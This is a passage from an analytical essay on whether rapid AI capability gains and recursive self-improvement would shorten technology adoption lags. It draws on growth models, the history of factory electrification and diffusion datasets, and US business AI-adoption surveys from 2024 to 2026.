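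Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, infinitely productive software work would add less than 1 percent to output. Making all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, infinitely productive would add 18 percent. That gain is sensitive to σ. It would be 50 percent at 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75.

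These calculations support the normal-technology thesis in a way that adoption lags cannot, because they still give a one-off gain of 18 percent when AI is infinitely capable and adopted instantly. But they leave out the effect of any discoveries the AI would make. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that if AI also finds ideas that improve other industries, it can add more than the share of the work it takes over.

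In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and the machines take over more tasks. If machines improve relative to workers as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version whose fastest case reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

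Each firm in this model automates a task as soon as machines become as cheap as workers, so the model does not assume slow diffusion, and its slow growth results from the weak links. Past adoption lags still enter through the data. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to the share of tasks that American businesses had automated, which rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call heroic, and instructed it to take into account the fraction of farms that had automated a task. The shares therefore measure what businesses had automated rather than what they could have automated with the machines of the time. If farmers took decades to buy a tractor that was already worth buying, the model would count that delay as time before the tractor was worth buying.

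Jones and Tonetti's model is sensitive to the pace of automation. Growth explodes only if the overall strength of the feedback exceeds 1. That strength is roughly (0.5 + 1.43x)/3, where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The history of American business gives an x of 1.7 and a strength just under 1, while the computer industry gives an x of 4 and a strength of about 2. The threshold is an x of about 1.75, so slightly shorter adoption lags would be enough to cross it. Growth would still take many decades to speed up, because the feedback is weak near the threshold.

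People who expect faster growth mostly disagree with Jones and Tonetti about x. The post on Windows on Theory assumes that AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time, doubles every six months. If the number of tasks that take at least a given time halves whenever that time doubles, the share of tasks left to people also halves every six months. AI would then go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97 percent of them in two years. The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores diffusion, and suggests that about 9 percent a year might be more reasonable.

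| Assumption | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until half of them are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, American business | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 4% | 17 years |
| Windows on Theory, cautious rate | 9% | 7 years |
| Windows on Theory, time-horizon rate | 75% | 6 months |

Some of the gap between 41 years and six months comes from physical work, about which we can learn little from measurements on software tasks, and some comes from adoption. Neither source separates the two. The speed of task automation also decides the outcome in a 2026 growth model that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

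How much growth a given lag prevents also depends on how much AI is worth once everyone has it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier review of the debate, judged it unlikely that slow automation would block explosive growth. Automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so growth should surge near the end unless those tasks need vastly more computing power than the first ones. The review's simulations assume that full automation would multiply world output by 100. If that increase were spread evenly over 20 years, output would grow about 26 percent a year. Over 50 years it would grow nearly 10 percent a year, and growth would fall below 5 percent only if the increase took about a century. So if AI is worth that much, a couple of decades of adoption lag would not make growth look normal. To argue that growth will stay normal, Narayanan and Kapoor would also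 need weak links, or a limit on what AI can do.

*GATE* (2025) describes a model built by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The model connects the computing power behind AI to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output. Its inputs include weak links, represented by a single constant for how far automated work can replace human work, and factors of production that nobody can increase. It leaves out laws that reserve certain work for people, such as the work of lawyers and judges, though Epoch AI hoped to include them in later releases. Slow diffusion caused by institutions is therefore neither an input nor a result. Any growth rate from this version of GATE is a forecast for a world without such laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it as one.

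Weak links delay benefits but not harm, because a firm has to automate nearly every step in a chain before it gains much, while Jones notes that damaging one link can be very costly. He gives the example of someone using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. The newsletter Future Economist, drawing on a lecture by Jones, likewise says that harm can begin with the first deployment, although the large gains come only once the last task is automated.

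### Returns to AI research

How fast AI would improve if it did its own research is a separate calculation, which usually starts from the observation that good ideas become harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives this as one of five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Researchers got more than 40 new drugs approved per billion dollars of spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to hire far more researchers and spend far more money.

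Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth that fast seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad concludes that claims like Bostrom's need many excellent reasons, and that their defenders have not given enough.

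The point about the burden of proof is fair, but the chip example is weaker evidence than it seems, because diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if they are steep enough. In those 43 years capacity doubled about 21 times. Progress kept its pace while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. If the chips themselves had done the research, so that doubling their capacity also doubled the effort, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

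Economists describe how steep a takeoff is with two numbers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)*, λ measures how much more progress extra research labour brings, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as AI software improves. In the standard model, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, divided by current quality raised to the power β. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate then rises if λ is larger than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, it doubles whenever quality quadruples. With λ at 1 and β at 2, it halves whenever quality doubles, and so falls towards zero. Slow diffusion doesn't affect this result, because the model assumes from the start that AI does all of the laboratory's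 research.

The model also leaves out compute, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Suppose the two count equally, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000. If the elasticity is 0.5, research output only doubles, because the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. If it is 2, output rises about 266-fold, because the researchers find ways to manage with fewer experiments. These figures are only illustrations, but whether a laboratory full of AI researchers would produce a takeoff depends on which elasticity is closer to the real one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the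 relative price of researchers and compute, but got inconclusive results.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most complete calculation so far. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement because people use it for many different things. They look for the conditions of a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their test is whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

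One number is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can train an equally capable system with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The second number is how much ability rises with efficiency. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. They have no figure for the third number, which is how much one more point raises a laboratory's effective research effort. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if each point raises effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

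Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold at which AI progress sustains its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions, and labour is only part of what research needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet reached the threshold, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

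The 15 percent threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. Published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency include 1.5-fold for small models, 2.5-fold for the largest models, and 3.5-fold for all stages of development. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates tenfold growth, also for all stages. Using 2.5 in the formula and changing nothing else raises the threshold to about 18 percent. Using 10 lowers it to about 7 percent, which reverses the conclusion because 9 percent would then be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI models grew 100-fold in six months. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a METR research note by two of the same researchers, acknowledges that the calibration is "very loose". It does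 not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Whether such an acceleration would shorten adoption lags depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy's work. The feedback inside a laboratory needs only narrow capabilities. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check each result, while staying mediocre at work that has little data and is hard to check. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. AI would then be much faster at writing the software that connects a hospital's systems, but this might add little to p in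 the lag formula, because persuading the hospital's staff to trust those systems takes broad skills. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might spill over, for instance if an AI system that pursues benchmark scores discovers a way for models to learn efficiently while in use. Learning from use is the slow part of Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop, so this discovery would be a particular problem for their argument.

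Laboratories also have adoption lags. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people, slow diffusion or regulation might keep people doing it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* includes this lag as an explicit input to its model, defined as the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. A laboratory that needs a year to reorganise its work around each new model gets ten rounds of improvement in a decade, while one that needs a month gets 120.

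A larger version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes the lags outside the laboratory. Better AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better still. Output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. The model takes as given how strongly AI's abilities affect output, and slow diffusion weakens this effect. If the effect is zero, only the feedback inside the laboratory remains. Slow diffusion therefore cannot stop a takeoff that this internal feedback sustains alone, but it could stop one that also needs money from customers.

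Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to think revenue from deployment matters for AI progress. Algorithmic progress has so far depended on ever more compute, and if that continues, even minor frictions in deployment would slow both revenue and further progress. Political resistance can have the same effect. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. But AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A laboratory whose products spread slowly can keep buying chips as long as investors expect customers to come.

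## Past technologies as evidence about adoption lags

Growth models take adoption lags as given, and most evidence about their length comes from history. The most common example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but it did not make American factories much more productive until the 1920s. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use this delay to argue that AI will also take decades to spread. Whether the delay also shows that lags persist during rapid progress depends on its causes, because better technology would have removed some of them but not others.

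### Why factories took forty years to electrify

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the first electric motors only replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about 78 percent by 1929, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990).

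The large gains from electricity in factories came once each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

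David and Wright blame the delay in electrifying factories largely on old factories that still worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric one would cost $60,000 a year in interest and wear, plus running costs. If the electric factory costs $60,000 a year to run, its total cost is $120,000, so the owner keeps the steam factory until it falls apart. If it costs only $20,000 to run, the total is $80,000, and she should rebuild at once. This part of the lag therefore depended on how good the new technology was.

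Some of the delay in electrifying factories came from the technology itself. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s large factories still found steam cheaper. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–1917. Faster progress in electrical engineering would have brought these improvements forward, but managers would still have had to learn how to run an electric factory, which Narayanan and Kapoor say required experimentation across industries. Unlike a motor, an AI system could suggest a new factory layout, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it worked.

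Some of the timing had little to do with electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to the combination of electrification and this new labour market. Diffusion that takes decades also need not be spread evenly over them. The lag ended quickly by the standards of the time, as electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent in ten years.

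### Lags for many technologies

One technology in one country is weak evidence. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, extended this research to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average lag of 41 years.

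These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, but a technology can arrive long before it has large effects. By this measure, electricity reached the United States almost at once. Fink and colleagues therefore also estimate how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives. The table gives some of their results, with the last column converted from logarithms.

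| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until arrival in a country | Intensity of use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

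Arrival lags have shortened. Fink and colleagues estimate that a technology invented a century after another arrives in about a third of the time. They summarise the change as a fall from 50 years (before 1950) to 15 years (after 2000), although the only two technologies in their sample from after 2000, 3G and 4G, have lags of 7 and 2 years.

The newest figures probably exaggerate how much adoption lags have shortened. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 cannot have a forty-year lag, and countries it has not yet reached are left out of the average. The mobile figures also count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption means use, not availability, so they could accept a two-year lag for 4G without changing their forecast. The internet is better evidence for their view, since it arrived within six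 years but developing economies still use it less than half as intensively as rich ones.

Solar power has the opposite problem, because its 56-year lag is measured from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, which was far too expensive for a power station. As with the early motors, engineers spent much of that time making the technology good enough to buy. A lag measured from invention therefore includes both slow improvement and slow adoption, and only slow adoption supports the claim that AI would spread slowly even in a fast takeoff.

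Fink and colleagues also find that differences between countries alone explain about 28 percent of the variation in arrival lags, while differences between technologies alone explain about 58 percent. This counts against the view that institutions set the pace regardless of the technology. It doesn't refute that view, because technologies differ in how much law and infrastructure they need, and countries share many institutional habits.

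Personal computers arrived about 14 years after their invention, with little variation between countries. Vietnam had as many per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. The economic benefits of information technology were less regular. The economist Paul Krugman notes that they came late and that the resulting productivity boom, in the 1990s and 2000s, ended disappointingly early. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he argues that this episode deserves as much weight as electrification, which other commentators on AI have relied on heavily. A long delay therefore does not guarantee a surge as large as the one associated with electrification in the 1920s.

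The arrival lag has nearly disappeared for AI software. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Any remaining lag must come from learning to use AI well, reorganising work and changing rules, none of which the arrival data can measure.

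### Predictive models and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases come from earlier kinds of AI. They argue that caution is the main reason most systems that predict what people will do still use decades-old regression methods. But they also argue that some human affairs, such as elections, are so unpredictable that no system can forecast them much better than trained people do. If reoffending by defendants is just as hard to predict, a more complex model would add little, and agencies' continued use of regression would not be an example of slow adoption.

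Epic's sepsis tool is also an ambiguous case. It performed well in tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, that input helped identify patients who turned out to have sepsis, but on a ward it only reflected what doctors already suspected. The tool missed most cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. These failures are a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but they came to light in hospitals that were already using the tool, so caution had not prevented its adoption.

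According to the AI Futures Project, there were still no good AI-based tools for predicting sepsis by mid-2025, yet a study had found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Tools that a doctor can open on her phone have spread faster than tools that a hospital has to buy, connect and approve. The 76 percent figure doesn't measure how much those doctors rely on ChatGPT's answers.

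Self-driving cars have long disappointed forecasters. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, reports a review of 31 predictions by industry insiders since 1960. Of these, 27 had come due, and all 27 were wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several American cities, but people still do nearly all the driving. For most of the past two decades there was no finished product to adopt, so the delay is evidence that real-world ability can grow slowly, which is a point about takeoff. The adoption lag, between having a car that can drive itself and its widespread use, has only begun.

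The self-driving industry provides evidence on the AI Futures Project's claim that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber was forced to sell it. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Waymo was the most careful and came out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety contributed to this result, though they acknowledge that Tesla's case was still open. Four companies are a small sample, and the pattern may not hold in work where failures are less public than a car crash and no regulator issues licences.

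### Whether better learning would shorten the wait

The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually need less data to learn, both about driving and about society. Some people become excellent social scientists by reading history and talking to others, with few or no formal experiments. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learns better might extract useful lessons from them.

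Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the most valuable knowledge, from drug testing to economic policy, requires interacting with people or even experimenting on them. Because mistakes in such experiments hurt people, Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not and should not let AI developers scale up the experiments rapidly. An AI system may also have to learn each organisation's unwritten knowledge separately, and privacy rules limit how much it can combine across organisations. They doubt that a single breakthrough will let AI learn every kind of task from a few examples. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

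Each side is right about a different kind of delay. If a system is slow because it needs a million examples, a better learner will need fewer. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, and even a brilliant experimenter could only reduce the number of patients or find an earlier indicator that regulators would accept.

Proving safety falls between these cases. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, a fleet would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company needs about that many miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are safer than this. That would take six years with 1,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year, or about seven months with 10,000 cars. Better learning would not shorten either period, but a regulator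 who allowed the larger fleet would remove most of the lag.

### Replacing a worker and equipping one

People need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, but the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI which replaces the worker can skip this step. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between a complement, which makes a worker more productive, and a substitute, which does the job instead. Illustrators will take decades to learn everything Photoshop can do, but their customers can stop hiring them the day an image generator becomes good enough. Branwen had been pricing decorative initial letters for his website, which would have taken months of correspondence and cost perhaps thousands of dollars. He dropped his search for an artist the night image generators got good enough. He compares this to settlers who set up a new town within days without waiting for the existing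 inhabitants to change how they live.

Electrification is a test of this argument because the first electric motors were substitutes. A mill owner could replace a steam engine with a motor and change nothing else, and for decades this brought little improvement. The gains came later, when engineers redesigned the factory. But a motor replaced only the source of power. If power is 5 percent of a factory's costs, even a free motor saves no more than 5 percent until the factory changes in other ways. A nearly free substitute for workers could cut a firm's costs by more than half without any redesign if wages are 60 percent of those costs.

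Branwen's case was also easy. He alone had to approve the letters, he could judge them at a glance, and a bad one would have harmed nobody. A hospital that replaced a nurse with AI would have to work out who notices that a patient looks frightened, and who is liable when nobody does. An AI system that did a nurse's whole job, including the parts missing from the job description, would avoid much of this trouble. In jobs like nursing, Branwen's shortcut therefore works only if the AI is very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI mostly to complement workers for a long time, which is a prediction about capabilities. To the extent that their slow timeline depends on workers having to learn new tools, it also depends on that prediction.

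New firms can also avoid reorganisation. The factory owner in the earlier example waited because she already had a building. A competitor with no building would compare the full cost of both kinds of factory and choose the electric one much sooner. Firms that start with AI doing most of the work would have the same advantage over firms that must first change their old routines, except in fields such as medicine, where newcomers need the same licences as everyone else.

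### Choosing the right precedent

Hanson expects AI to spread slowly. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he uses "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology and argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to spread because firms had to reorganise and build complementary equipment. He expects the current boom to end like those that ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and admits he believed the hype then. He no longer tracks the technical details closely, and says nobody needs to in order to see the big picture. This is the independence claim in its purest form, because his forecast depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, whatever AI can do.

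The economist Tyler Cowen says his view that AI will take off relatively slowly does not rest on pessimism about AI models. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that people become a tighter bottleneck as AI becomes more productive. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of drug approval will limit how many reach patients. Sectors that improve slowly, such as government and universities, also tend to become a larger share of the economy as others get cheaper, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He cites the standard lag of up to forty years for electricity but expects AI to spread faster.

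Cowen's argument gives a reason why adoption lags might persist despite fast progress, but the list of past lags does not. Suppose one historian thinks that institutions slow down every technology, and another thinks that they slow down only technologies that cannot help with their own adoption. Both would have predicted a forty-year lag for electric motors, so that lag is not evidence for one view over the other. The same is true of cars, telephones and nearly everything else in the datasets, because they all improved at the pace of human engineers and none could redesign a workplace or answer a regulator's questions. The internet is a partial exception, since people could use it to download the software and instructions they needed to use it. Its arrival lag was short, but that may also be because it ran over existing telephone lines.

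*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to classifying AI as a normal technology. It argues that AI resembles search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, more than it resembles personal computers, and that a technology which imitates thought may not belong in the same category as electricity. Most past forecasts of sudden change were wrong, but taken to its limit, that observation would rule out any change larger than those people have already seen. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, but it argues that slow adoption is evidence only about the institutions adopting a technology, not about the technology.

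Comparing two generations of AI in one sector would be a better test than any precedent, because it would show whether the more capable one spread faster under the same rules and in the same organisations.

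## Adoption data since 2024 compared with the pace of capability gains

AI's recent history partly tests whether faster capability gains speed up adoption, because AI models began to improve faster in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. If the speed of capability gains doesn't affect diffusion, AI should have kept spreading at its old pace. If better AI shortens adoption lags, the spread should have sped up too, perhaps after a delay.

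Comparing adoption with capability gains since 2024 only partly tests whether slow spread depends on a slow takeoff. The capability gains fall far short of a takeoff, and prices, publicity and investment changed at the same time. People also disagree about what to count.

### Users, hours and professions

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it took up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a forty-hour week. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produce about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. Generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which took three years to reach 20 percent of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a computer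 was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try.

Their guide to AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. These models reason at length before they answer. Use rose dramatically in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that picks the model automatically. The episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capability has little effect until somebody builds a good product around it. But most of the delay came from users ignoring a menu, and one release removed that obstacle.

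The AI Futures Project prefers figures for particular professions. Besides the 76 percent of doctors who used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, it cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help write code. In another survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group also doubts that hours of use are the right measure, because Amazon has changed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

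The group argues from these figures that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It says that some government archives still resist computers, but that this matters less than the fact that a politician three levels above the archivist won an election by being good at Twitter.

The argument suits the AI Futures Project's fears about a race better than it suits a forecast of growth or employment. The fastest competitor sets the pace of a race between laboratories or armies. But a country's output is the total from all its firms, so a few fast firms cannot change it much until they grow large or others copy them.

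Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion. Having access to a tool, or having tried it, is weak evidence of how long people use it or what for. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. These are fair corrections to the headline numbers, but they leave the thesis hard to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how many hours, or which uses, would count as fast diffusion.

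### Firm adoption around the 2024 acceleration

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular series on AI use by firms. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, and until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, by Dror Poleg, fits two connected straight lines to the answers and estimates from the data when the trend changed. Growth in the share of firms using AI rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024, a few months after Epoch's turning point for capabilities.

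New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Early growth is roughly a constant percentage each year, so the yearly gain in percentage points grows even if nothing else changes. That doesn't seem to be enough to explain the acceleration in AI adoption. Adoption was about 4 percent in late 2023, so a rise of 1.2 points was growth of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, adoption would have risen about 1.5 points the next year, but it rose 4.4.

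The date of the bend is suspicious, however, because the Census Bureau began collecting from a new sample on 12 August 2024. It selects a new one every year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. If the new sample contained more AI users, the series would have jumped at once. Poleg's method fits lines that have to join up, so it would have turned some of the jump into a steeper slope.

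In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large firms seemed to fall from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. The drop caused alarm, but it may also reflect a change of sample, since the Bureau had switched samples again on 14 July. Poleg calls the break he found exploratory, and it is weak evidence that firms adopted AI faster when the models began improving faster.

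In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question, asking about AI use in "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had said yes in September 2025, before the change, and about 30 percent did so by February 2026, after it. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to more than double in five months. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an economist at the Bureau opposed the change because it meant starting the record again. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and handles business payments, supported it because firms also use AI for functions such as hiring and accounting.

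### Firms that use AI in 2026

The most consistent data run from November 2025 to July 2026, when the Census Bureau kept the same question and sample. Over those eight months, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). By early October it was 24.6 percent. This roughly matched what firms had expected. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys up to May, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

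Large firms are ahead, with 40.7 percent of those with at least 250 employees using AI by October, but the differences between sectors are less predictable. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows AI use among health care and social assistance businesses rising from 18.1 to 27.6 percent between November 2025 and early October 2026, while use among all firms rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. Heavy regulation did not keep health care behind the average. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a clinic that uses AI to transcribe notes counts as a user, and that the law barely restricts such uses.

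On 19 October the Bureau reworded its question to follow a September executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the most recent figures, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering yes slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27 to 28 percent, so the small fall in the headline figure doesn't show that firms are giving up on AI.

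Other surveys give much higher numbers:

- In October 2026, 56.8 percent of Ramp's business customers paid for AI, according to the company's economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) speaks of more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's figures cover only its own customers.
- Among nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69 percent worked at firms that actively used AI.
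- A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme gives 86 percent, up from 56 percent in 2024, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Reputable estimates of adoption thus range from a quarter to six sevenths. The surveys agree more closely on how much people use AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4 percent of a forty-hour week and close to the top of the 2024 range for American workers. Executives are not typical workers, but if they are a fair guide, time spent with AI has grown much more slowly than the models' abilities.

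At Ramp, growth in the number of paying customers has slowed so much that Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggests the market is at the top of its S-curve and any further growth must come from heavier use. By contrast, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projects that the share of firms using AI in its member countries will rise from 20.3 percent in 2025 to about 45 percent by the end of the decade, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

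In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". In his account, hype makes people experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to adopt. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present, but it does not support the independence claim, because in his model people adopt a tool as far as they find it useful, and a much better AI system would be useful to more of them.

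### Revenue and the firms that pay it

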